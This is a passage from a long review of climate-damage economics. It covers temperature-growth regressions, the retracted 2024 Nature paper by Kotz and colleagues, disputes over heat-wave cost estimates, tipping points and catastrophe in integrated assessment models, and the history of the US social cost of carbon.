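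growth = country constant + b₁T + b₂T² + trend + error

T is the country's average temperature in that year. The country constant accounts for lasting differences in growth between countries, so the estimate comes from comparing each country with itself in different years. This avoids the main weakness of comparing Helsinki with Madrid. With the T² term, the estimated effect of warming can be positive in cold countries and negative in hot ones.

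Burke, Hsiang and Miguel projected that unrestrained warming would reduce world GDP per person by 23% in 2100. In *Global Non-Linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production*, a critical comment on their paper, Barker notes that this is about nine times Nordhaus's 2018 estimate.

Much of a gap like this can come from an assumption about how long the harm lasts. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year, and a permanent rise in temperature lowers its growth to 1%. The table shows how far output falls below its original path after 75 years:

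| Growth stays at 1% for | Output lost after 75 years |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% |
| 10 years | 9% |
| All 75 years | 52% |

Economists say warming has a level effect when it moves the economy to a slightly lower path, after which the economy grows as fast as before. Warming has a growth effect when it lowers the growth rate itself for a long time. Stern's structural objection to DICE is that warming in the model has almost only level effects.

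All three cases look the same in the first year, so researchers have to study the years that follow. If the weather returns to normal and growth rebounds enough to return output to its earlier trend, the effect was on the level of output. If the economy never catches up, the effect was on growth. The rebound is easy to miss among recessions, wars and swings in commodity prices.

The evidence for permanent growth effects is weak. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) draws on a 2021 study by Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton, who compared about 800 versions of the equation relating temperature to GDP. They tested each version on data not used to fit it. Temperature did not significantly help to predict growth, but the tests gave more support to effects on the level of GDP.

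Several later studies support something in between. Centorrino, Massetti and colleagues (2026), in *Macroeconomic Consequences of Sustained Warming*, find that growth slows for as long as temperatures keep rising above what a country is used to, and recovers as people adapt. Warming of 0.01°C a year reduces annual growth by 0.05 percentage points. If the effect is proportional, warming of 0.03°C a year for 75 years would reduce world income by about a tenth. That is more than twice the loss in the DICE-2023 baseline for 2100, but far short of economic collapse.

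A more basic problem with these studies is that they use responses to yearly weather to estimate the harm from lasting warming. Farmers cannot switch crops for one unexpectedly hot summer, but they can adapt to a hotter climate, so the estimates may be too high. They may also be too low, because a country can get through one bad harvest with stored grain and borrowed money but may not get through twenty. *The Economic Impact of Low- and High-Frequency Temperature Changes* (2025) separates slow movements in temperature from yearly fluctuations. In a panel of 50 countries, it finds that the slow movements had a fairly large negative effect on growth, which suggests that yearly fluctuations are a poor guide to the effect of slower changes.

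Even the direction of the estimated effect can change with the data. Earlier global studies implied that warmer years raise growth in Europe by 0.18 percentage points on average. *Economic specialization and heterogeneous temperature-economy relationships suggest net costs of climate change* uses data for individual districts and finds a reduction of 0.19 points. Except in the very coldest and hottest places, warm years slowed growth in fairly cold districts and raised it in warmer ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. Finbar Curtin and Matt Burgess go further in a 2026 working paper, *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, arguing that historical data cannot yield reliable estimates of climate damage.

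### Weather in the rest of the world

The equation above includes only a country's own weather. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig used global temperature instead. In a working paper first circulated in 2024, they measured how world output changed in the several years after unexpected movements in global temperature, of the kind that natural variability causes. They estimated that 1°C of warming reduces world GDP by 12%, which implied an SCC of more than $1,000 a ton. In DICE-2023, warming from 1°C to 2°C reduces output by about 1%. Bilal and Känzig attribute their high estimate to extreme weather, which follows global temperature more closely than any one country's average temperature.

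Neal, Newell and Pitman (2025), in *Reconsidering the macroeconomic damage of severe warming*, tested a similar idea on three existing models. They assembled data on 169 countries between 1962 and 2022, estimated each model with local weather only, and then added the global averages of temperature and rainfall. The table shows the median loss of world GDP in 2100 if emissions are very high, compared with a future in which governments cut them quickly:

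| Model | Local weather only | With global weather |
|---|---|---|
| Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) | 28% | 86% |
| Kahn and others (2021) | 4% | 19% |
| Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024) | 11% | 40% |

Neal and colleagues suggest trade as the explanation, a hypothesis that still needs testing. A country with a bad harvest can usually buy food from others that had a good one, but in a year that is hot nearly everywhere, many harvests may fail together and prices may rise for everybody. The Kahn model gives the smallest losses because it assumes that people eventually adapt fully to any climate.

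Neal and colleagues then fitted a new quadratic damage function to the results and put it into DICE-2023. The model's optimal policy now held warming to about 1.7°C, close to the Paris targets, instead of 2.7°C. Like Dietz and Stern, they got this result without lowering the discount rate.

It is much less certain whether the new function is right. Global temperature has only one value a year, the same for every country, so a dataset with thousands of observations contains only about 60 values of it. If something else slowed the world economy in several of the hot years, the estimated effect of heat could include that slowdown. Neal and colleagues' result held when they accounted for El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. But they measured uncertainty by resampling countries at random. Each sample still covers the same hot and cool years, so the method probably makes the global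 effect look more certain than it is.

Trade and extreme weather are plausible channels, and leaving them out probably biases the older estimates downward. But a loss of 86% is hard to take literally. The local version of the same model projects a 139% gain for Greenland, which suggests that the equation is unreliable so far outside past experience.

The treatment of seasons makes a smaller difference than adding global weather, which more than tripled the losses in all three models. To project damage, researchers often take a region's present daily temperatures and raise them all by the expected change in the annual average, although in many places summers are warming faster than winters. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, a November 2026 working paper by Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, uses data from 1,659 regions to calculate the resulting error. Allowing for daily changes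 lowers annual growth around mid-century by a further 0.052 percentage points (range 0.015 to 0.088), which adds about 16% to the damage. The correction raises damage in the northern mid-latitudes, where summers are warming faster than the annual average, and lowers it in the far north, where winters are warming faster. Researchers can easily remove the error at the global level by using the average warming for each month.

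### The retracted *Nature* paper

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), published "The economic commitment of climate change" in *Nature*. They divided countries into regions, about 20 per country on average, and included daily temperature swings and extreme rain as well as yearly averages. They also estimated from the data how long a shock to growth lasts, instead of assuming that it lasts one year or forever. They concluded that world income in mid-century would be 19% lower than without further climate change, a loss of $38 trillion a year. With high emissions, the loss reached 62% by 2100.

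Financial regulators soon adopted the results. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors, publishes scenarios that help its members examine how climate change could affect banks. NGFS (2024) introduced the new damage function that November and reported significantly higher estimated losses. According to Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done*, the estimates had tripled, to 15% of world GDP by 2050 (with 2°C of warming) and 30% by 2100 (with 3°C).

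Hsiang and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, found the problem by removing one country at a time from the data. Only removing Uzbekistan changed the projections substantially, the Daily Herald reports. In the dataset, Uzbekistan's GDP fell by almost 90% in 2000. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the error to the figures for 1995 to 1999, which used market exchange rates instead of rates that allow for differences in prices. The later figures came from another source, so GDP appeared to plunge where the two sets met. Without Uzbekistan, according to The Times of Central Asia, the projected loss fell from 19% to 6% for 2050 and from 62% to 23% for 2100.

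A second critique came from Christof Schötz, who also works at PIK (Schötz 2025, in *Matters Arising*). Kotz and his co-authors had treated regions of the same country as independent. Dividing a country into 20 regions gives 20 times as many observations, but little new information if the regions rise and fall together. Schötz found that the growth the model left unexplained had an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country, where 1 means that they move in step. When he corrected for this, average temperature no longer had a statistically significant effect, and the damage under high and low emissions could not be told apart before 2100, whereas in the original paper they separated in 2049.

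The authors broadly accepted the criticisms and posted a revised analysis in August 2025. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) gives a mid-century loss of 17%, or $32 trillion a year. That is five times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C, down from six times in the original analysis. The likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the estimated chance that damage by mid-century would cost more than preventing it fell from 99% to 91%.

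The authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 because the changes were "too substantial for a correction", according to the notice in *Nature* quoted by Retraction Watch (2025). They plan to submit a new version for peer review, and Kotz told the Associated Press that the heart of the study was unchanged.

The revised central estimate is not firm, because it depends heavily on choices about data and method. Dropping Uzbekistan from the original analysis removed two thirds of the mid-century loss, while correcting the country's data removed less than a tenth. The revision also made other changes at the same time, including to how it controls for economic trends unrelated to climate.

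Schötz also told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved his objection. The revision allows for correlation between regions within 500 kilometers of each other, because its authors found little beyond that distance. But in Schötz's figures, regions of the same country are as closely correlated when they are more than 1,000 kilometers apart as when they are closer. Schötz has the better argument on this point, because a shared economy links these regions and a correction based on distance misses much of the problem.

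NGFS (2025) told users to keep the retraction in mind when applying the scenarios, and repeated that the estimates had never included sea level rise, tipping points or future adaptation. New scenarios with an updated method are due at the end of 2026. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* defends the field by arguing that a dispute about the size of the damage does not remove the threat. This is true, but central banks had used the retracted paper for its estimate of the size.

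### The cost of heat waves

A similar dispute has begun over the cost of extreme heat. Callahan and Mankin (2022), in *Globally unequal effect of extreme heat on economic growth*, measured the temperature of the hottest days of each year. According to Carbon Brief's *‘Poor tropical regions’ suffer greatest economic damage from worsening heatwaves*, they found that climate change had made the hottest five-day period 0.77°C hotter on average between 1992 and 2013. They estimated that this had cost the world $5 trillion to $29 trillion, with the heaviest losses in poor tropical regions. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, they used the method to attribute $28 trillion of losses to 111 fossil fuel companies.

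The statisticians Abraham Wyner and Ryan Brill have since published a reanalysis of the 2022 study in *Science Advances*, where the study first appeared. Roger Pielke Jr., a longstanding critic of such attributions, built on their work in *A $28 Trillion Mistake* (2026), rerunning both studies with the original data and code. He published the results in his own newsletter.

Pielke's most serious objection is that the estimated losses depend on the temperature scale. They are $28 trillion in Celsius, $43 trillion in Fahrenheit and $359 trillion in Kelvin. The model multiplies the temperature of a hot spell by the region's average temperature. Switching from Celsius to Kelvin adds 273 to every reading, which changes the product. The model's separate temperature terms should cancel this change, but he finds that the calculation of losses left some of them out. Real losses cannot depend on the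 temperature scale, and anyone with the code can check the objection.

Pielke also found that output in 14 regions of Honduras appeared to rise by 76 to 395% in 2001 because the source of the data had changed. Removing those 14 observations, out of more than 20,000, cuts the $28 trillion by a third. Measuring growth in local currency, so that a currency crash does not count as lost production, cuts it by half. A fourth correction, to the timing of delayed effects, raises it to $39 trillion. With all four corrections, the results range from a gain of $5 trillion to a loss of $2 trillion.

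Some of these corrections are more debatable, such as the choice of currency data, and Pielke has invited Callahan and Mankin to reply. But as in the Kotz paper, faulty data from one small country had a large effect. Extreme heat may cause large losses, but the $28 trillion figure should not be used as evidence of that unless Callahan and Mankin can answer the objection about the temperature scale.

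### What could settle the matter

Researchers should be able to resolve some of these disagreements by agreeing on how to treat regions or countries that rise and fall together, rerunning their analyses without each country in turn before publishing, and testing their equations on years they did not use to fit them. Experiments can also extend the sector-by-sector method beyond past experience. For example, an agronomist can grow wheat in a chamber 5°C warmer than today's fields, and a physiologist can measure how much work people manage in extreme heat.

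It will take longer to learn whether growth recovers from lasting warming. Suppose the world warms by another 0.5°C over the next 25 years. If Bilal and Känzig are right, this will eventually cost about 6% of world output, or a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year if the loss is spread evenly over the period. In DICE-2023 it costs about 0.6%. The difference matters greatly for climate policy, but it would be hard to detect, because nobody can say to within a quarter of a point how fast the world economy would have grown in a stable climate.

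Economists cannot yet observe the damage at higher temperatures. The weather statistics cover variations of roughly 1°C, so every damage estimate for 4 or 5°C extrapolates well beyond them. Experiments on crops and workers cannot show whether governments would survive the loss of a coast or a monsoon. In the hotter baseline of the DICE-2023 working paper, the world passes 5°C only in the first half of the next century, and economists would then need decades of records to see whether growth recovered. Governments have to decide this century on the emissions that would cause that warming.

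## What happens when catastrophe is put into the models

No records show what 5°C of warming would cost, but modellers can add a large loss to the equations and see how much the results change. Economists have tried this with steeper damage curves, models of particular tipping points and disasters that strike at random. These experiments can test whether the models can represent a catastrophe and whether it then determines the social cost of carbon, as Pindyck believes, but they can't show how likely a catastrophe is.

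### A damage curve that bends upward

Weitzman thought the DICE formula reasonable for moderate warming and unbelievable for extreme warming. Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, therefore kept it and added one term:

share of output kept = 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

The squared term comes from DICE. At 3°C, the new term adds less than 0.01 to the denominator, but at 6°C it adds 0.91, and the world loses half its output.

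| Warming | Output lost, DICE term only | Output lost, with the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1% | 1% |
| 3°C | 2% | 3% |
| 4°C | 4% | 9% |
| 5°C | 6% | 25% |
| 6°C | 8% | 50% |
| 8°C | 13% | 87% |
| 12°C | 26% | 99% |

The DICE-2007 equation gives 9% at 6°C. Weitzman's figure is 8% because he used a slightly smaller coefficient, taken from a graph in Nordhaus's 2008 book.

Weitzman assumed that the world would lose half of its output at 6°C and 99% at 12°C, then solved for the two numbers in the extra term that produce those losses. He did not estimate the term from data. He chose 12°C because of the research on lethal heat that Stern also cites, and 6°C because he considered it about the most that people can imagine. He wrote that "all damage functions are made up", especially those for extreme situations.

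His comparison shows that evidence from moderate warming cannot determine which of the two curves is right. They differ by about one percentage point at 3°C, much less than published estimates differ from one another, but by 42 points at 6°C.

### When a small probability outweighs everything else

Weitzman argued for concentrating on extremes because the least likely outcomes can add the most to the expected loss. Higher temperatures are less likely but do more harm, and the harm becomes enormous as people are left with almost nothing. The extremes dominate the expected loss if the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks. Weitzman published the limiting case in 2009 as the "dismal theorem". In Cai's summary (*The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, 2020), the amount society should pay to avoid the risk could be infinite if the uncertainty has no bounds. The most likely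 damage would then hardly affect the choice of policy.

In 2012 Weitzman avoided the infinity by capping warming at 18°C, and tested how much the extremes still mattered. In his deliberately crude model, consumption grows by 2% a year for 150 years, then the whole climate loss occurs at once, and growth resumes from the lower level. He set δ at zero and η at 3, which gives a discount rate of 6%, slightly above the 5.5% in DICE-2007. He assumed that climate sensitivity has a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C.

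If greenhouse gases settle at the equivalent of 750 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which is close to the level under the best policy in some cost-benefit models, the median eventual warming is 4.3°C. If the probability distribution has a tail of medium thickness, there is a 19% chance of at least 6°C and a 0.4% chance of at least 12°C. Under the DICE damage curve, people today would give up almost nothing to avoid this future, but under the steeper curve they would give up 42% of their consumption, now and in every later year.

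Weitzman then varied his assumptions, keeping the steeper curve:

| Assumption changed | Share of consumption people would give up |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Thin tail | 19% |
| Fat tail | 73% |
| Warming capped at 12°C | 9% |
| Warming capped at 24°C | 62% |
| Loss arrives after 100 years | 75% |
| Loss arrives after 200 years | 11% |
| Growth of 1% a year | 84% |
| Growth of 3% a year | 5% |
| δ at 1.5% and η at 2, as in DICE-2007 | about 1% |

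Pindyck's 2012 test assumed mild damage, and a very fat tail produced a very low payment. With steep damage, the fat tail produces a much higher payment than the thin one, so the shapes of the tail and the damage curve have to be judged together.

Most of the 42% pays for protection against temperatures that are nearly impossible in the model. Lowering the cap from 18°C to 12°C cuts the payment to 9%, although the chance of passing 12°C was only 0.4%. Weitzman himself expected such temperatures to take thousands of years to reach. The 15% chance he gave to a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C also looks high now that the IPCC has narrowed its range.

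The last row of the table shows that a steep damage curve and a small chance of disaster are not enough to justify strict policy if the disaster is far away and the modeller gives less weight to later generations. The DICE-2007 values give almost the same discount rate as Weitzman's, but they reduce the payment from 42% to about 1%. With δ at 1.5%, a loss of welfare 150 years from now counts for about a tenth as much as one today. With η at 2 instead of 3, society is also much less averse to losing nearly everything.

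Weitzman concluded that the answer depends on assumptions about extremes that people can barely know, and he doubted that a more realistic model would fix this. He still favored limits on greenhouse gases as insurance, because nobody could quickly reverse a mistake. He cited research showing that if carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, the concentration would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before industrialization.

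### Eight tipping points in one model

Weitzman's curve gives the size of a catastrophe but not its cause. Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, began with the physical processes. They found 52 papers that had put at least one tipping point into an economic model. Many of these used a shortcut, such as an arbitrary cut in world GDP, and only 21 represented the underlying physics even in simplified form. From this smaller group, Dietz and colleagues rebuilt the equations for eight tipping points inside a single IAM. The last column shows how much each one changes the average SCC on its own:

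| Tipping point | What it does in the model | Change in SCC |
|---|---|---|
| Methane frozen in ocean sediments | Releases methane | +13.1% |
| Thawing permafrost | Releases carbon dioxide and methane | +8.4% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | Raises sea level | +2.9% |
| Greenland ice sheet | Raises sea level | +1.8% |
| Indian summer monsoon | Reduces India's output through floods and droughts | +1.3% |
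| Amazon rainforest | Releases carbon dioxide as trees die | +0.1% |
| Atlantic current | Slows, which reduces warming in some countries | −1.4% |
| Arctic sea ice and snow | Changes how much sunlight the surface reflects | −1.7% |
| All eight together | | +24.5% |

The tipping points affect one another through global temperature. Gas from permafrost, for example, warms the planet, which influences the other seven. Dietz and colleagues used a survey of experts to add connections that do not run through global temperature, covering 44 of the 56 possible links. The combined effect equalled the sum of the separate ones because interactions that raise the cost cancelled those that lower it.

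In dollars, the average SCC rises from $52 to $65 a ton. A few runs with very large increases pull this average up. The median increase is 18.8%, and the 99.5th percentile is 132%. The often-repeated figure of about a one-in-ten chance that the SCC at least doubles comes from a wider set of 32,000 runs, in which Dietz and colleagues also varied discounting, emissions, damage and the size of the methane release. The average increase across those runs was 42.8%.

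The figure for Arctic ice is negative because the strength of the feedback changes with temperature. Ice and snow reflect sunlight, so their loss adds to warming. Standard models include this feedback at constant strength, as part of a fixed climate sensitivity. In the rebuilt equations, it weakens as less ice remains to melt. The planet warms faster at first than in standard models but less in the long run, so making the feedback more realistic lowers the SCC.

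Modellers are still correcting the climate equations. Cai reports that in 2025 Folini and colleagues compared DICE-2016 with full-scale climate models and found its climate system miscalibrated. DICE-2023 had already replaced that system with a version of FAIR, the carbon-cycle model that Dietz and colleagues used.

Dietz and colleagues calculated how the eight sets of equations behave together. They took the size of each disaster from earlier papers, and some of those sizes are very uncertain. Methane from ocean sediments accounts for more than half of the total increase, but its effect ranges from 4% to 49% depending on how much gas escapes. The loss of the Amazon costs almost nothing in the model because only the carbon is counted, which equals about five years of current emissions, and not the lost species or anything else the forest provides.

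The increase also depends on how long the harm lasts. In the model, each year's damage reduces a starting income, which is a mixture of two quantities:

starting income = φ × income without climate damage + (1 − φ) × last year's actual income

Warming affects only the level of income when φ is 1, and it affects growth when φ is 0. Dietz and colleagues set φ at 0.5 because they saw too little evidence to prefer either extreme. When φ is 0, the SCC reaches thousands of dollars even without tipping points, and tipping points add a further 87%. Whether warming affects growth, the question Stern raised, therefore matters far more to the SCC than whether the model includes these eight tipping points.

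Tipping points also make the future less predictable, increasing the spread of possible consumption in 2050, relative to its average, by 79%. If η rises from 1.5 to 2, which makes society more averse to risk, the average increase in the SCC grows from 24.5% to 58.2%, but the median increase is only 22% because a small number of terrible runs pull up the average. Pindyck and Weitzman predicted this pattern, although it appears here only when aversion to risk is fairly high.

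### The argument over 1.4%

Dietz and colleagues also converted their results into a damage curve, in which the eight tipping points lower world consumption by an average of about 1% at 3°C of warming and about 1.4% at 6°C. Keen, Lenton and colleagues called the second figure inconceivable in a 2022 letter to the same journal, *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*. They pointed out that the Earth was last 6°C warmer about 40 million years ago. They also rejected an earlier study, used by Dietz and colleagues, that found a small economic gain from losing the Atlantic current. Other researchers expect that loss to cause a catastrophic fall in food production.

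Most of the letter concerns harm outside markets, such as damage to ecosystems. In one of their checks, Dietz and colleagues borrowed a curve from an older model, MERGE, which sets this harm at 2% of income for 2.5°C of warming. Keen and colleagues traced the 2% to government spending on the environment in the mid-1990s, when the world had warmed by 0.5°C. If the harm were 2% of income at 0.5°C and grew with the square of warming, it would equal almost all income at 3.5°C.

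Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Keen et al*, answered that the 1.4% covers only the extra damage from tipping points, and that total damage at 6°C is much larger. They agreed that their estimates were probably too low, as the original paper had said. Most of their analysis excluded harm outside markets, but including it raised the effect of tipping points only from 24.5% to 26.9%. They also objected that the alternative curve treats all American environmental spending in the 1990s as a response to climate change.

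Dietz and colleagues make the stronger argument about the curve, because the alternative would put the harm at 8% of income for 1°C of warming, which the world has already passed. They are also right about what the 1.4% measures, but Keen and colleagues still have reason to doubt the figure, because 1.4% is very little for the combined effect of eight such changes. It is low partly because the runs stop in 2200, long before an ice sheet could finish melting, and partly because some harm is left out. In their reply, Dietz and colleagues did not defend the result for the Atlantic current. They had conceded in the original paper that their equations left out changes in rainfall, wind and marine life, so the sign of that result could easily be wrong.

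### Disasters that strike at random

In an ordinary Monte Carlo exercise with DICE, the planner in each run knows exactly what will happen. Averaging the resulting policies does not show what a planner who must decide before knowing should do, and Cai warns that it can give very biased answers.

In *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015) built DSICE, a version of DICE-2007 without this foresight. Each year the planner chooses a policy knowing the probabilities but not the outcome, then sees what happens and chooses again. Each choice takes into account every possible future and how the planner would respond to it. The study took a few million processor-hours on a supercomputer, whereas DICE-2023 runs in seconds on a personal computer.

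A tipping event in DSICE can strike in any year once the world is warmer than a threshold, T₀. The probability in a given year is:

p = 1 − exp(−λ × (T − T₀))

λ measures how quickly the danger rises with temperature. As an illustration, let T₀ be 1°C and λ be 0.003. At 2°C, the chance is 0.3% a year, or about 26% over a century. At 3°C, it is 0.6% a year, or about 45% over a century. Cutting emissions lowers the odds but never guarantees safety.

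Once the event begins, the damage grows through several stages of random length towards a final level that is also random. The share of output kept becomes:

share of output kept = (1 − J) / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

The denominator is the usual DICE damage, with coefficients π₁ and π₂. J is the additional loss from tipping, and it does not fall if the planet cools again.

In DICE, η measures both how much people dislike risk and how much less a dollar is worth to richer generations. Raising η to represent more caution therefore also raises the discount rate. DSICE uses a separate number for each, which lets the modellers match what people pay to avoid financial risk.

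Cai and colleagues give the SCC per ton of carbon. The table converts their values for 2005 to tons of carbon dioxide:

| Version of the model | SCC for 2005 |
|---|---|
| DICE-2007, no risk | about $10 |
| Random economic growth | $17 (range $10–31) |
| Random growth and a tipping event, main case | $34 |
| Other plausible assumptions about tipping | up to $97 |

Before an event, the social cost of carbon (SCC) includes the value of preventing or delaying it. When the event strikes, that part disappears and the SCC drops at once, even though most of the damage is still to come. With both risks in the model, the SCC lies between the values that each risk produces alone, so their effects are not additive.

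The SCC also becomes unpredictable. With random growth alone, its expected value in 2100 is $78 a ton of carbon dioxide, but there is a 10% chance that it exceeds $190 and a 1% chance that it exceeds $325. Cai and colleagues see this as a reason to develop ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. The technology might not be worth its cost in the average future, but it would be very valuable in a bad one and could take decades to develop. In the journal version of the study, Cai and Lontzek (2019) again found that both kinds of risk substantially affect the SCC.

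Results are much larger when a model includes several tipping points together. Cai describes a 2016 version of DSICE with five: the Atlantic current, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon, and a shift towards more persistent El Niño conditions. Including them raised the initial SCC nearly eightfold. In that model, one event can make others more likely, so the SCC may jump rather than drop when an event occurs.

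Dietz and colleagues also included four of those five tipping points, but found an increase of only 25% from eight. The gap comes largely from how each team represented the damage. Dietz and colleagues traced it through physical changes such as extra warming and higher seas. They counted only the harm for which somebody had written equations, so they probably left out a lot. DSICE subtracts a share of output that the modellers choose, so it can include any amount of harm.

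Cai and colleagues found that the possibility of an irreversible loss at an unknown date can raise today's carbon price well above the price in a model without risk, and that this holds over a wide range of assumptions. But they assumed the odds of tipping and the loss that follows, so DSICE is better evidence of how risk affects the carbon price than of how large the risk is.

### Why DICE recovers from almost anything

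Even when a modeller makes the damage in DICE extremely large, the model's economy may not collapse. Keen and colleagues tested this in their 2021 review by raising the damage coefficient until the program failed. They started from 0.00236, the value in a recent version, which gave a maximum loss of 3.9% of output under the best policy. Raising it to 0.18236 gave a maximum loss of 98.5%, with only 2.3°C of warming. Consumption fell below $400 a person per year, which may be too little to live on, and then began to grow again. At 0.16236, the economy stagnated for a long time but caught up with the standard run by 2500.

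The main reason is exogenous growth, which means that damage cannot slow the growth of productivity. If damage cuts output to a fiftieth of its former level and productivity growth then raises it by 2% a year, output recovers fully in about 200 years.

Keen and colleagues also blame two other assumptions. First, everyone in the model always has a job and population follows a fixed path, so people go on working through conditions that would kill many of them. Second, the production function lets them produce with hardly any machines or buildings. At the lowest point, the capital stock is worth about 5% of a year's output, compared with more than three years' output in the United States in 2019. These two assumptions stop output from vanishing, but only rising productivity can make it grow for centuries. Keen and colleagues found that output recovers even if no carbon dioxide is removed from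 the air after 2160, though removing it speeds up the recovery.

Keen and colleagues conclude that DICE cannot produce a collapse however extreme the damage. This goes too far, because their evidence is a set of computer runs rather than a mathematical proof, and the program found no valid solution at a coefficient of 0.19236. They suspect a different software setting would raise this limit, but they did not show that a solution exists at every level of damage.

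They also tested only the best policy, under which a planner who foresees the damage stops all industrial emissions at once. With a coefficient of 0.18236, the formula removes all output at 2.34°C. The DICE-2023 baseline passes that temperature this century, so without a drastic change of policy, the same damage curve would reduce output to zero. DICE can break down in this way, but it cannot represent a social collapse in which people die, institutions fail and knowledge disappears.

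Dietz and Stern's versions of the model, in which damage lasts and living standards fall, came closer. Keen and colleagues expect that living standards would eventually recover even in these versions, but the published runs end shortly after 2200.

### Does only catastrophe justify strict policy?

Pindyck wrote in his 2012 paper that the economic argument for stringent emissions cuts was "far from clear", and he thought only the possibility of catastrophe could make it clear. Later results support his view at high discount rates but not at low ones.

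With a constant discount rate of 2%, DICE-2023 gives an SCC of $176 a ton from a smooth damage curve with an allowance for tipping points. In 2022, Kevin Rennert and colleagues reached a similar figure, about $185, using a new model that adds up damage in separate sectors and a discount rate of about 2%. Most of their total came from ordinary damage, mainly heat deaths and farming losses. Both figures are several times the official US value at the time of Pindyck's survey, and neither depends on a large chance of ruin.

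Damage short of catastrophe can justify strict climate policy, as a low discount rate can. With Neal and colleagues' damage curve, the best policy in DICE-2023 came close to the Paris targets without a lower discount rate. Their estimate is uncertain, but it describes damage that builds up gradually. Cai and colleagues found that "bad, but not catastrophic" tipping events can produce a very high SCC. They consider this a stronger basis for policy than Weitzman's argument, because nobody can estimate the probability of the worst outcomes well.

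Pindyck's premise is better supported at the discount rates Nordhaus prefers. In Dietz and Stern's experiment, where the rate was about 4.5%, the steepest damage curve gave a carbon price about three times as high as the quadratic one. Large losses accounted for most of that price, but they began this century. Weitzman's disaster, 150 years away, counted for almost nothing under the DICE-2007 values. Catastrophe can therefore account for most of the carbon price at a high discount rate if it comes fairly soon. At a low rate, a distant catastrophe matters too, but ordinary damage already justifies a high price.

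How far Pindyck's claim holds also depends on what counts as a strict policy. He set the threshold at a cost of 2 or 3% of GDP a year. By the cost formula in DICE-2023, avoiding half of all emissions in 2020 would have cost less than that. Ordinary damage could therefore justify much deeper cuts than governments have made, and his claim could still be true. It is most plausible for a policy like ending all emissions at once.

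## Do the numbers help or mislead governments?

Before 2008, US agencies generally put no value on carbon emissions when they weighed a new rule. They began using one in 2008, and in 2025 the White House told them to stop. Over those years, the official number sometimes changed because of new evidence and sometimes because an election had changed the administration.

### From no value to $21 a ton

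The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration set fuel-economy standards for pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles in 2006. It put a dollar value on several benefits of burning less fuel but none on the avoided carbon dioxide, because it considered the published estimates too uncertain. Several states and environmental groups sued, and in Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA, a federal appeals court in San Francisco found the omission arbitrary. The judges accepted that the estimates varied widely, but wrote in their final 2008 opinion that the value of cutting carbon emissions was "certainly not zero".

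Federal agencies have used such estimates since that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). At first each agency chose its own estimate. The Department of Transportation's fuel-economy rule for model-year 2011 vehicles valued a ton at $2 counting only harm to Americans, and at $33 counting harm worldwide.

In 2009 the Obama administration set up an interagency working group to agree on a single method. *Developing a Social Cost of Carbon for US Regulatory Analysis*, by Greenstone, Kopits and Wolverton, three economists who took part, explains that the group standardized three inputs across DICE, PAGE and FUND but otherwise left the models unchanged, including their damage functions.

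One was a set of five scenarios for population, output and emissions. Four assumed little or no new climate policy. In the fifth, governments held greenhouse gases to the equivalent of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The group weighted all five equally, in effect giving strong global action a 20% chance. For climate sensitivity, it used Roe and Baker's distribution, adjusted to have a median of 3°C, a two-thirds chance of lying between 2 and 4.5°C, and no chance of exceeding 10°C.

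The group chose three discount rates. It chose 3% partly because safe government bonds had returned about 2.7% a year after tax and inflation. It added 5% for the possibility that climate damage is worst when the economy is booming, in which case cutting emissions would help most when people are already well off. It included 2.5% to allow for uncertainty about future interest rates and for the possibility that cutting emissions helps most when people are poor.

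With 10,000 random draws for each pairing of a model and a scenario, the group had 150,000 results at each discount rate. At 3%, the results for a ton emitted in 2010 were:

| 5th percentile | 25th | Median | Mean | 75th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −$9 | $4 | $14 | $21 | $28 | $65 |

Negative values are possible because in FUND the first 3°C or so of warming does more good than harm. The mean is one and a half times the median because a minority of runs produced very high values.

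The group made the mean, $21, its central value and told agencies to also test their conclusions at $5, $35 and $65. The $5 and $35 values are the means at discount rates of 5% and 2.5%, and $65 is the 95th percentile at 3%. Pindyck's complaint that the government gave a false idea of how much anyone knows is a little harsh, because the group gave agencies a thirteenfold range along with the central value.

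Greenstone and colleagues also warn against using the SCC to judge a coordinated global agreement, because it values only small changes in emissions. A treaty might noticeably change the odds of catastrophe, unlike an efficiency rule for vending machines. Pindyck and Stern were asking a broader question than the one the official figure was used to answer.

### What moved the number

The table shows the central value for one ton emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars. The $21 for 2010 corresponds to $32 here because of inflation and because the SCC rises over time.

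| Period | Central value | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | $32 | First joint calculation |
| 2013–2017 | about $51 | Newer versions of the same three models |
| 2017–2021 | about $7 | Only harm within the United States counted |
| 2021–2023 | $51 | Return to the earlier value |
| From 2023, at the Environmental Protection Agency | $190 | Lower discount rates and new models |
| From 2025 | None | White House instruction |

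In 2013 the working group did not change its scenarios, climate sensitivities or discount rates, so the whole increase came from the modellers' revisions to their models. Defenders of IAMs had hoped the process would work this way.

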